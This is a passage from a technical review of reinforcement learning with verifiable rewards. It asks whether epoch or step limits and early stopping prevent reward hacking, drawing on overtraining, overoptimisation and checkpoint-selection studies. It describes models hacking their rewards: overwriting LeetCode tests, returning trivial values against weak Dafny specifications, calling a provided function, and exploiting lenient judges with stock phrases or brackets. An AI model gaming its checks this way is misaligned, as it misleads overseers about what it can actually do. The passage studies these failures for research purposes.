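A limit on epochs is appealing partly because, unlike a hacking detector, it needs no outside knowledge. But the idea comes from supervised training, where a model that sees the same examples too often starts to memorise them. Memorisation can happen in RLVR even with a perfect verifier, so evidence that repetition does harm doesn't show that it causes reward hacking.

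In supervised training, each pass shows the model the same text, but in RLVR the model writes new responses to the same problem on every pass. It therefore has no fixed text to copy, though it can still memorise the answer or settle on one way of reaching it.

### Twenty passes over one set of problems

In their overtraining study, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Each step used 1,024 problems, so the run took only 140 steps. After epoch 5, the model kept improving on the training problems but not on new ones. Problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts made up 16.0% of the training set early on and 64.3% by the end, so most of the later training was on problems where the model had little left to gain.

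On two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, the extra epochs did harm that a single attempt hardly reveals. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average Pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With k at 256, this is already close to 1 for a problem that the model solves one time in eight, so making the model more reliable on that problem adds nothing. Losing a rare success costs a lot. Here is an invented example with two problems:

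| | Success per attempt, before | Success per attempt, after | Pass@256, before | Pass@256, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problem | 50% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Harder problem | 1% | 0.1% | 92% | 23% |
| Average | 25.5% | 30.1% | 96% | 61% |

Training can produce this pattern because it reinforces the solutions that the model already finds most often, and less common approaches lose probability.

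Chen and colleagues found that some problems the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training. More problems went from solvable to unsolvable. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight rollouts had failed, Pass@256 rose above the original model's level on the harder benchmarks. Standard GRPO would have learned nothing from those problems, but the researchers gave each wrong answer a fixed penalty.

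They also tried stopping earlier, using a variant of the algorithm that gives correct answers less weight. Each cell shows Pass@1 and then Pass@256:

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| 10 epochs | 75.6 / 96.0 | 37.3 / 74.9 | 37.6 / 78.3 | 10.2 / 56.7 |
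| 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |

Stopping at five epochs preserved more of Pass@256 on three of the four benchmarks, but Pass@1 was 0.6 to 2.9 points lower than with longer training. The later epochs are therefore useful to someone who needs one good answer.

The scoring slightly favors the original model. It accepts a response if any boxed expression matches the reference answer, a lenient rule that rewards boxing several guesses. Switching to this rule raised the original model's scores on every benchmark. The study also covers only one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

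Training for many epochs doesn't always reduce Pass@k. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 epochs on 5,000 MATH problems. On three years of AIME problems, the trained model beat the original at every number of attempts up to 32. That may be too few attempts to show the loss that Chen and colleagues found at 256.

### Reusing problems without training for longer

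More epochs also meant more steps in Chen and colleagues' run, so it can't show whether the harm came from seeing the same problems again or simply from training for longer. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, separated the two by keeping the total fixed:

number of different problems × uses of each = total training

A model could reach a total of 50,000 uses, for example, by training on 50,000 problems once, 2,000 problems 25 times or 500 problems 100 times. The researchers kept the mix of difficulty the same in each subset and presented the problems from easiest to hardest. Error on new mathematics problems was about the same when each training problem was used up to 25 times, but the model clearly overfitted at 100 uses.

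Their test measures only single-attempt accuracy, so it could have missed a loss of rare solutions. Otherwise the two studies agree fairly well, because 20 epochs did not lower single-attempt accuracy in Chen and colleagues' run either.

Some repetition can speed up learning. In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) reused problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. These problems give the strongest training signal because the variance of a 0-or-1 reward, which is p × (1 − p) for a success rate p, is highest when half the attempts succeed. Reused problems could fill up to three-quarters of a batch, and each could be reused up to 15 times, with at least ten steps between uses. Accuracy rose faster than in ordinary training at first, then levelled off at about the same point. They blame the plateau on reusing problems too aggressively.

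The model also learns less from later passes, because problems that it always solves no longer change the weights. In one experiment in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), 443 more problems had reached this state by step 80.

### One problem and over a million responses

In the most extreme test of repetition, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight responses to each copy. Training on one of these problems raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same accuracy the model reached with a set of 1,209 problems that included it. Nearly all the other problems they tried raised accuracy by about 30 points or more.

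One of those others was a question about the pressure of wind on a sail. Its reference answer was 12.8, but the exact value is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.70. The untrained model gave that value in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%. Training therefore rewarded the less accurate answer, and the model still improved on other problems.

The model's success rate on the sail problem approached 100% before step 100, but its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. When the model trained on the problem that had matched the larger set, average accuracy rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The model visibly overfit to the sail problem only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million responses, when it mixed the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages. Even then, its answers to test problems remained readable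 and accurate.

Much of the improvement came from learning to format answers correctly. The conference version of *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reports that the MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, but that only 8.6 points of this gain remain after correcting for format. A term in the training objective that encourages varied responses also helped, and it raised the score by 27.4 points when used alone, with no reward for correct answers.

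Follow-up studies have found that the result depends heavily on the model. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that one example is enough only when the model is already well suited to the task. On logic puzzles, models quickly learned the training puzzle and improved on others of the same type, but not on different types. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports broader gains from a single problem designed to combine several disciplines. Training on it improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology as well as mathematics, and worked better than training on naturally occurring problems.

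Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared training sets of 8 to 2,048 problems with correct reference answers. They call the reward saturated once it reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. With eight mathematics problems, the results on MATH-500 were:

| Model | Reward saturated at | Gain by then | Largest further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
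| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Step 302 | 29.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Step 170 | 32.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Step 55 | 10.8 points | None |

The Llama model learned the training problems fastest and gained least from them. Its responses were varied, but the reasoning often didn't support the answer, which suggests it had memorised the answers. Fine-tuning a Llama model on worked reasoning before RLVR made it learn more slowly and generalise better. With the same verifier and number of passes, eight problems can therefore be enough for one model but lead another to memorise the answers.

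### When the reward levels off within one epoch

Some evidence seems to support a very short limit. In Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters trained on MATH problems, and continuing beyond 70% to 80% of a single epoch brought negligible gains. The reward rose slowly at first, then sharply, and began to level off after about a fifth of the training. They propose stopping when

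(reward now − reward k steps ago) / (reward now − reward at the start)

falls below a chosen threshold. If the reward has risen from 0.30 to 0.60 in total but only from 0.59 to 0.60 over the last k steps, the ratio is about 0.03.

This is a sensible way to save computation, but the curves show reward on the training problems, which is a poor guide to what the model can do on new ones. In the one-problem experiment, test accuracy kept rising long after the training reward had levelled off. The reverse also happens. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, interrupted training every ten steps and kept only the strongest single component of the change in each weight matrix. The training reward ended up much lower than in an ordinary run, but test accuracy was only slightly lower. Much of the ordinary run's extra reward had apparently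 come from fitting the training problems. (Discarding the other components is not a good remedy, as it damaged the models' performance on safety questions.)

The studies differ mainly because they vary and measure different things:

| Study | Repetition | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | One pass | Training reward | Little gain after 70–80% of the pass |
| Chen and colleagues | 20 passes | Pass@1 and Pass@256 on new problems | The first levels off after 5 passes, then the second falls |
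| Tan and colleagues | Up to 100 uses, total fixed | Single attempts on new problems | No clear harm up to 25 uses, overfitting at 100 |
| Wang and colleagues | One problem, over a million responses | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Gains continue past step 1,000 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 8 to 2,048 problems | Accuracy on new problems | Depends on the model's earlier training |

The training methods differ too. Ghosh and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This may have made the reward level off sooner.

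The number of training steps in an epoch also varies widely. An epoch took about seven steps in Chen and colleagues' run and four in Yin and colleagues'. With the larger training set that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, it took about nine, and test accuracy stopped improving around step 1,000, after more than 100 passes. A one-epoch limit would have ended all three runs within about nine steps.

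### Answers to familiar problems grow alike

Repeated training on the same problems can change a model's responses even when they are all correct. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps and repeatedly sampled 32 responses per problem. The responses to each problem became steadily more alike in wording, logic and meaning. They usually fell into a few groups, each with a similar line of reasoning, rather than converging on one solution.

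To compare familiar and new problems, the researchers counted three-word sequences that appeared in at least half of the responses to a problem, keeping those that were part of the mathematical reasoning:

| Step | Problems used in training | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 856 | 840 |
| 100 | 2,240 | 1,684 |
| 150 | 3,817 | 2,639 |
| 200 | 4,673 | 3,476 |

Between steps 50 and 200, the count grew about 5.5-fold on training problems and 4.1-fold on problems the model had never seen. Most of the convergence therefore carries over to new problems, and avoiding repeat passes would probably remove only a small part of it.

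The difference still gives some indication of which problems a model trained on. The researchers' detector samples several responses to a problem and counts the edits needed to turn each one into the most similar other response. Given a training problem and a new one, it identifies the training problem about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It can't detect hacking, because similar responses may be correct solutions or copies of the same exploit.

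### Instability with a sound verifier

Long runs can also go wrong because of errors in the training calculation. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied one such failure in a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each word-piece.

RLVR systems usually generate responses with one program and update the weights with another. Both use the same weights, but small numerical differences lead them to calculate slightly different probabilities. For each word-piece, the ratio

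probability in the training program / probability in the generating program

should be 1. If it isn't, some word-pieces count for more or less than they should, and training in effect maximises

intended objective + unintended term

The unintended term depends on how the mismatch between the programs correlates with the credit each token receives. Updates that strengthen this correlation raise the total without improving the answers, and they can also widen the mismatch. Dong and colleagues call this objective-level hacking, by analogy with reward hacking.

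Reweighting word-pieces to compensate for the mismatch slowed its growth, but didn't stop it, and improved accuracy on AIME 2024. These results support the proposed explanation. Clipping, which GRPO uses to keep updates small and stable, apparently made the mismatch worse, since it grew faster when clipping was stricter. Another algorithm, which clips whole responses instead of single word-pieces, avoided the unusual growth.

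Even with the correction, the two sets of probabilities had clearly drifted apart by the 900th weight update. At four updates per batch of 128 problems, that is less than two passes over the roughly 17,000 training problems. The drift builds up with the number of updates, so limiting updates could contain it, but avoiding repeated problems would not. Regrading the responses would not reveal the cause, because the verifier grades them correctly.

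### Exploits that work on new problems

Overfitting and hacking can occur in the same run. For *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in Dafny, a language whose checker proves that a program meets its formal specification. The model made about 13 passes, or epochs, through 618 tasks. Its reward on 265 separate tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 by epoch 11, then fell slightly to 0.539 while its reward on the training tasks reached 0.752. The widening gap is typical of overfitting, and stopping at epoch 11 would have avoided it.

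Part of the earlier rise to 0.581 came from programs that exploited weak specifications in the separate tasks. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another included a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it instead of writing the calculation. Tan inspected only five of the separate tasks, too few to estimate how common such programs were. But because these exploits also worked on tasks outside the training set, they raised the score that a team would normally use to choose the best epoch.

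Other experiments show that repetition isn't necessary for hacking. Egashira and colleagues' models learned the "python" exploit while seeing new sums at every step, and training against the judge that accepted "Thought Process:" ruined a model within one epoch. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with the sufficiency check was citing clearly more features than the models in all the other runs within the first 50 steps, and this padding also passed the verifier on new cases.

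An epoch limit should be more useful against errors tied to single problems, such as a wrong reference answer. At eight rollouts per pass, a model gets eight chances to learn that answer in one epoch and 160 in twenty. But these errors usually do the least damage, and an exploit that works on every problem can be reinforced on every problem. If a team trains for one epoch on 80,000 problems instead of 8,000, with the same batch size, no problem appears twice, but the run has ten times as many steps in which to learn the exploit.

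## Can stopping early prevent hacking in principle?

A step limit restricts how far training can move a model from its starting point, even if no problem appears twice. In theory, this works well if true accuracy rises and then falls. But the team still has to know roughly when accuracy peaks, and it can't tell that from verifier reward.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found such a peak in language models trained on learned rewards. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then trained a language model to score well with one of the smaller models.

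They measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. The true reward gained followed the formula

gain = d × (α − β log d)

where α sets the early rate of improvement and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors catch up. (This β has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty.) With invented values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, the curve looks like this:

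| d | KL divergence | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, whatever the values of α and β. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so if the peak came at step 300, the model would be back to its original quality by about step 815.

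On this curve, stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late. A run that stops at half the peak distance gets 85% of the maximum gain, while one that stops at twice that distance gets 61%. A cautious limit would therefore be a good choice if the curve applied and the team knew roughly where the peak was. But the peak moves a lot when β changes. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5, and in the experiments β fell as the reward model got larger.

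The safe distance also depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a best possible gain that grows roughly in proportion to

√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that training may use. Once K reaches about log M, moving further brings no more gain and risks a decline. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M only from 6.9 to 12.6, so 300 times as much data justifies less than twice the KL budget. The formula fitted their experiments well, although they selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training with reinforcement learning.

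The curve's exact shape is less certain than the existence of a peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, but a simple quadratic in d fits about as well.

### Why a 0-or-1 verifier can behave differently

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding extra length that no longer helps. Simple random noise in the scores would make the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy, but would not make it fall.

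A learned reward model also gives graded scores, so there is usually a higher score to pursue, and the highest scores are increasingly likely to be mistakes. A 0-or-1 verifier gives every accepted response the same score. Under pure filtering, the baseline that Li and colleagues use, true accuracy therefore only rises, so there is no peak at which to stop. In the earlier example, where a quarter of responses passed at the start, d never exceeds about 1.2, because filtering can't push the KL divergence beyond log(1/0.25), or 1.39.

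Choosing the best of several responses shows the same difference. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study methods that sample several responses and favour those with high scores. They prove that, for a broad class of these methods, true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or turns exactly once. But they assume that every response has a different score. With a 0-or-1 verifier, the best of n responses is simply any accepted one. If the verifier rejects no correct answers, the accuracy on a problem is

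(1 − hacked share) × (1 − (1 − pass rate)^n)

which can only rise with n.

Actual RLVR doesn't follow the filter exactly, so true accuracy can still fall. Whether it does depends on the exploit and the model, and distance alone is a poor guide. In the KL example at the start, raising an opening phrase from 1% to 90% of responses moves the model a distance d of only about 1.9. On the invented curve above, the true reward would still be rising at that distance. Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. They also expect their formula may fail for models capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately.

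### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) gives a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall. The paper studies small artificial environments, such as a grid that an agent has to cross. In these environments, a list of numbers can describe any policy by recording how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. A reward is a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the policy's average reward.

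Each reward defines a direction in the space of policies, so any two rewards have an angle between them. When the angle is 0°, they rank all policies identically. When it is below 90°, moving straight in the proxy reward's direction also raises the true reward.

Training can't move the policy in a straight line for long, because no action's frequency can fall below zero. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and when training reaches a face, it has to move along that face. Each new face turns the path further from the direction of the proxy reward, and eventually following it may reduce the true reward.

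In an example on a flat map, the proxy increases fastest to the east and the true reward increases fastest 40° north of east. Training first moves east, which improves both. It then hits a wall and slides along it, 60° south of east. The proxy still rises, at half its original rate, but the true reward falls because the path is now 100° away from the direction that increases it fastest.

The rule is to stop as soon as

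proxy reward gained per unit of distance < sin θ × initial rate

where θ is the largest angle that the true reward could make with the proxy. On the map, sin 40° is 0.64 and the rate along the wall is 0.5, so training stops at the wall. If the rate of gain only ever falls, as it does when training always takes the steepest path, this stopping point has the best worst case of any on the path.

The rule is too cautious if the true reward points 40° south of east instead. The path along the wall is then only 20° away from that direction, so continuing would have been almost ideal. The rule still stops at the wall because the proxy is the same in both cases.

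Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on several kinds of environment, varying the strength of optimisation rather than counting training steps. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. However, using the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the two rewards were close together.

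The researchers chose both rewards, so they could calculate the angle between them. A team that has only the proxy must estimate the angle, for example from expert judgments of the true reward. If the estimate is too low, the rule may give no protection.

Applying this to a language model is much harder. The largest random environments had 512 situations and up to four actions, so about 2,000 numbers described a policy. For a language model, every possible beginning of a response is a separate situation. A vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces gives 10^15 possible beginnings that are three word-pieces long. Sampling responses can give only a noisy approximation.

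The angle also counts every possible response equally, however unlikely the model is to write it. If each whole response is treated as one action, and a verifier accepts 99 wrong strings for every right one out of a vast number of possible strings, the angle is about 84°. Under the rule, training then stops as soon as progress drops 0.5% below its initial rate. Nobody could measure the rate that precisely in a real training run. A judge that accepts random gibberish probably accepts far more than 99 wrong strings for each right one, even if the model never writes most of them.

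### Four shapes of true accuracy

Without such a guarantee, the value of stopping early depends on how true accuracy changes during the run:

| True accuracy | Best checkpoint | What a well-chosen limit can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rises, then falls | The peak | Keep the gain and avoid the decline |
| Falls from the start | The untrained model | Reduce the damage |
| Rises, then levels off | Any on the plateau | Save compute |
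| Stays high while the reasoning gets worse | Accuracy can't identify it | Protect the reasoning, if something else measures it |

Training for a limited time gives a more accurate model than both longer training and no training only when accuracy rises and then falls. This happened in the medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the score was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. Stopping at step 200 would have avoided the first model's loss, but it would still have scored lower than the model trained with the better verifier. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise states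 that reducing optimisation pressure doesn't fix an unreliable reward.

Performance can fall from the start of training, as it did in the simulation by Moya and colleagues when half of the accepted responses were hacks before training began. Every trained checkpoint was worse than the original model, so a shorter run could only reduce the damage. In their language-model experiment, limiting training could at best have kept correctness close to the original 30.5%.

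In the decimal-arithmetic experiments, one model was trained with a verifier that accepted near misses. Its accuracy rose, then leveled off about 16 points below what it reached with a perfect verifier. Stopping when the plateau began would have saved most of the computation but would not have closed the gap.

Hacking can also grow while true accuracy stays flat. If verifier reward rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while the share of rewarded responses that are hacks rises from 20% to 40%, true accuracy is 0.48 both times, but hacks go from 12% to 32% of all responses. Stopping early then has a benefit beyond saving computation if a wrong answer that looks right does more harm than an obvious failure.

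*Stays high while the reasoning gets worse.* In the access-rule task that Arunkumar and colleagues used, the model already stated the right decision almost every time before training. Its decision accuracy therefore had no room to rise and then fall, and could not show when the explanations started to get worse. The explanations got clearly worse under the sufficiency check, but the decline was within the margin of error when the verifier checked only the decision. The researchers could detect a decline only because they could measure the explanations exactly, which few real tasks allow. Measured this way, the quality of the reasoning can follow any of the other three shapes, and whether stopping early helps depends on which one it follows.

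### Why verifier reward can't show the best point

If training follows the exact average gradient, verifier reward never falls, so it has no peak to show when to stop. A change in its slope isn't enough to identify that step either, because reward may level off once the model has learned the task or an exploit, and a sudden rise can come from a new skill or a new hack.

The proof that hacking can't be detected from the training record alone also rules out a reliable stopping rule based on that record. In the simulated run where half of the accepted responses were hacks at the start, the best plan is not to train at all. If the designer had wanted the hacks too, true accuracy would equal verifier reward and rise throughout, so the best plan would be to train to the end. The training record is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the record stops at the same step and is wrong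 in at least one of them. A fixed limit on epochs has the same problem, since the team sets it without evidence about which answers are correct.

The theoretical results avoid this problem by using information from outside the training run. Karwowski and colleagues' method requires a limit on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues' method requires samples of the true reward to find the point where it starts to fall.

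A team that regularly measures true accuracy can still stop at the wrong time. Khalaf and colleagues include a case in which true reward first falls and then improves. Similarly, in arithmetic training where the "python" exploit worked only some of the time, one model began to recover after an initial collapse. A team that stopped at the first drop would have kept a damaged model. The proof of a single turning point covers only certain ways of selecting responses, so it doesn't guarantee that accuracy in an RLVR run changes direction only once.

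### Learning rates and KL penalties

Lowering the learning rate is another way to limit how far the model moves. In the simulation by Moya and colleagues, the model's position depended almost entirely on

number of steps × learning rate

so 400 steps at a rate of 0.05 led to nearly the same place as 50 steps at 0.4. The approximation got better as the rate fell. A lower rate therefore delays a peak without making it higher, and a step limit from one run can't be reused in another with a different learning rate. If the peak comes at step 300, halving the rate moves it to about step 600.

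These were exact updates in a very small model. In a language model, larger updates can also change the path. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, higher learning rates often led to more hacks. But every run had the same number of steps, so a higher rate also allowed more total movement, and the experiment can't fully separate that effect from a change in path.

A KL penalty limits the model's distance from its starting point more directly than early stopping does. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the true reward at a given distance was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty made the true reward settle earlier, much as early stopping would. The researchers caution that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

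For a 0-or-1 verifier, Moya and colleagues derive a limit on the distance. If training starts from the reference model and follows the exact gradient, then

KL divergence ≤ (1 − starting pass rate) / penalty strength

and the share of responses that are hacks can change by at most √(KL divergence / 2). Suppose that half of all responses pass at the start. With a penalty strength of 0.001, the value DeepSeek-AI used for R1-Zero, the KL divergence could be as high as 500, which guarantees nothing about hacks. To guarantee that hacks rise by no more than 10 percentage points, the penalty strength would have to be 25. The same calculation would then prevent the share of correct answers from rising by more than 10 points, because the penalty limits the size of a change and not its direction.

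## What happened when training was cut short?

The checkpoint saved at step 200 of a training run is the model researchers would have had if they had stopped there. They can therefore use the checkpoints from one run to study shorter limits, instead of training a separate model for each.

The learning rate complicates this, because many teams lower it gradually over the planned length of a run. In Wong and colleagues' 400-step runs, for example, it follows a cosine curve, falling fastest in the middle. If it reaches zero at the last step, the first 200 steps account for 82% of the learning rate summed over all 400. A run planned for 200 steps would reach only 50% of that sum. A model stopped halfway through a long run has therefore had more opportunity to learn an exploit than one that completed a run half as long.

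Of the experiments relevant to stopping early, only the LeetCode runs use a strict verifier. The others use language-model judges, rubrics, a similarity score or simulated reward models, so their results may not apply to tasks with a strict verifier.

### Limits fixed in advance

The verifier in the LeetCode runs requires a program to pass every test, but the model can overwrite the tests. All ten runs on the hard problems ended in hacking within 400 steps, compared with six of ten on the easier ones. Wong and colleagues continued the easy runs to step 800, or about 13 epochs, to check whether easier problems only delay hacking. They found only minor differences in hacking and performance on the test problems.

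The first 400 steps seem to have largely determined whether a run hacked. The hacking rate did not rise noticeably over another 400 steps, which it should have done if the clean runs were just slower to hack. Stopping at step 400 would have been too late to prevent hacking in six runs and would have made little difference to the other four.

The experiment doesn't show why the clean runs stayed clean. The model may have come to solve many of the easy problems in all 16 attempts, and a group of attempts that all succeed doesn't change the weights. A low learning rate late in training could also explain it. The team couldn't extend any other runs within its budget, so the result covers one small model, one exploit and one set of easy problems.

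The difficulty of the training problems affected the model's accuracy more than the extra training steps did. Even when the model hacked, it was about 4 percentage points more accurate after training on the easy problems than on the hard ones.

### The same two epochs at two batch sizes

To prevent hacking on the hard problems, a limit would have to be much shorter than 400 steps, and epochs are an awkward unit for setting it. In the team's first LeetCode runs, hacking emerged at around steps 80 to 100. There were 992 training problems, with 16 problems per step and 16 responses per problem. Suppose another team copies this set-up, doubles the number of problems per step and stops after two epochs in both cases:

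| Problems per step | Steps in two epochs | Onset if it depends on steps | Onset if it depends on responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 124 | 80–100 | 80–100 |
| 32 | 62 | 80–100 | 40–50 |

With 16 problems per step, a two-epoch limit ends training at step 124, after hacking has emerged. Doubling the number of problems per step to 32 moves the end to step 62, which is before hacking emerges if it still takes at least 80 steps.

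But the larger batch also contains twice as many responses. If onset depends only on the number of responses, hacking emerges at steps 40 to 50, and the limit again comes too late. The actual onset probably falls between the two estimates. Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier with more rollouts per problem, although they didn't vary the number of problems per step in that comparison.

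A shorter limit doesn't always solve the problem either. In the decimal-arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, training collapsed within a single epoch.

### Twice the usual length without hacking

A long run can also stay free of visible hacking when the reward is hard to exploit. In *ViCo*, Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code that reproduces a chart from a picture of it. A program, rather than a learned judge, matches the text and shapes in the original and reproduced charts and scores their similarity in wording, layout, style and colour, weighted equally. Unlike a strict verifier, it gives partial credit for partial matches.

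A standard run lasted about 1,000 steps. To look for delayed hacking, Duan and colleagues continued one run to 2,000 steps and had GPT-4o grade the charts at regular intervals. If each step used 64 different charts, the longer run made about 13 passes through the 10,000 training charts. The reward and GPT-4o's grades rose together, with no sign of the divergence that hacking would cause. After step 1,500, the grade fell slightly, from 3.6 to 3.5. They recommend stopping between steps 1,000 and 1,500 to save computation, not to prevent hacking.

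When a judge, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL, replaced the similarity score as the reward, the training reward soon jumped almost to its maximum, but the independent grades stayed flat and low. A step limit was unnecessary with the similarity score and could preserve little improvement with the judge.

The clean result depends on GPT-4o's grades, which are not very reliable for complicated charts. On charts with at least four panels, the grades had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human judgments, compared with 0.46 for the similarity score. On simple charts, both correlations were above 0.7. GPT-4o graded the long training run on a benchmark with many multi-panel charts, so it could have missed some loss of quality.

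### Going back to the best checkpoint

A team can train for longer than it needs and keep the checkpoint that does best on a trusted benchmark, instead of choosing a limit in advance. Huang and colleagues did this when training with the judge that accepted a lone bracket as a correct answer. The judge could accept answers that the rules had rejected, so the reward was only partly strict.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics problems, DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1. The table gives the average score of each run's best checkpoint on six mathematics benchmarks:

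| Source of the reward | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| Rules and the original DeepSeek judge | 57.3 | – |
| Rules and General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 |
| Rules and the fine-tuned DeepSeek judge, which the model hacked | 55.6 | 55.5 |

Going back to the best checkpoint avoided the collapse at the end of the hacked run on DeepScaleR and kept most of the benefit of training. The model gained 14.6 points, compared with 16.3 in the best clean run. But the judge was meant to improve on the rules, and this checkpoint beat them by only 0.6 points. With the original judge, which is less accurate on ordinary answers, the advantage was 2.3 points.

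On Skywork-OR1, the best checkpoint of the hacked run scored 3.2 points lower than the best checkpoint trained with rules alone. Stopping the hacked run at the best moment would therefore still have produced a worse model than training without the judge.

One likely reason is that the hacked run had less useful training time. Its reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades at around step 400 of 700, while the clean runs could keep learning. The judge's mistakes may also have distorted training before the divergence became visible. Each verifier had only one run, so chance could account for some of the difference, particularly the 0.6 points on DeepScaleR.

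The researchers also trained a model on questions from science and other subjects. After training with the fine-tuned judge, it scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%. Training with rules alone raised the score to 41.4%, and adding General-Verifier raised it to 45.0%. These scores may come from the end of each run rather than its best checkpoint, so they don't show how the model would have scored if training had stopped earlier.

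These runs also show that a training limit transfers poorly from one project to another. Each step used 1,024 problems with eight responses each, so the model had written about 3.7 million responses by step 450, when the reward on DeepScaleR jumped. In the LeetCode runs, hacking emerged after 20,000 to 26,000 responses. A cap of 25,000 responses would have ended the DeepScaleR run in its fourth step.

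Choosing a checkpoint this way requires a benchmark whose grader the model hasn't learned to fool. Mathematics has many such benchmarks, but a team usually uses a language-model judge because its task has no reliable check. The scores in the table are also somewhat too high for every run, because Huang and colleagues chose the best checkpoints using the same benchmarks they report results on. A team could avoid this by choosing checkpoints with one set of problems and measuring them with another.

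### Comparing the model with itself

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to tell when to stop training without an outside grader. In its experiments, a language model checks each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric, that is hidden from the model being trained.

The signal is called the self-internalization gap, or self-gap. At each checkpoint, the researchers show the model the rubric and have it write ten responses to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the same responses would be if the model had not seen the rubric:

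self-gap = average of (log probability without the rubric − log probability with the rubric)

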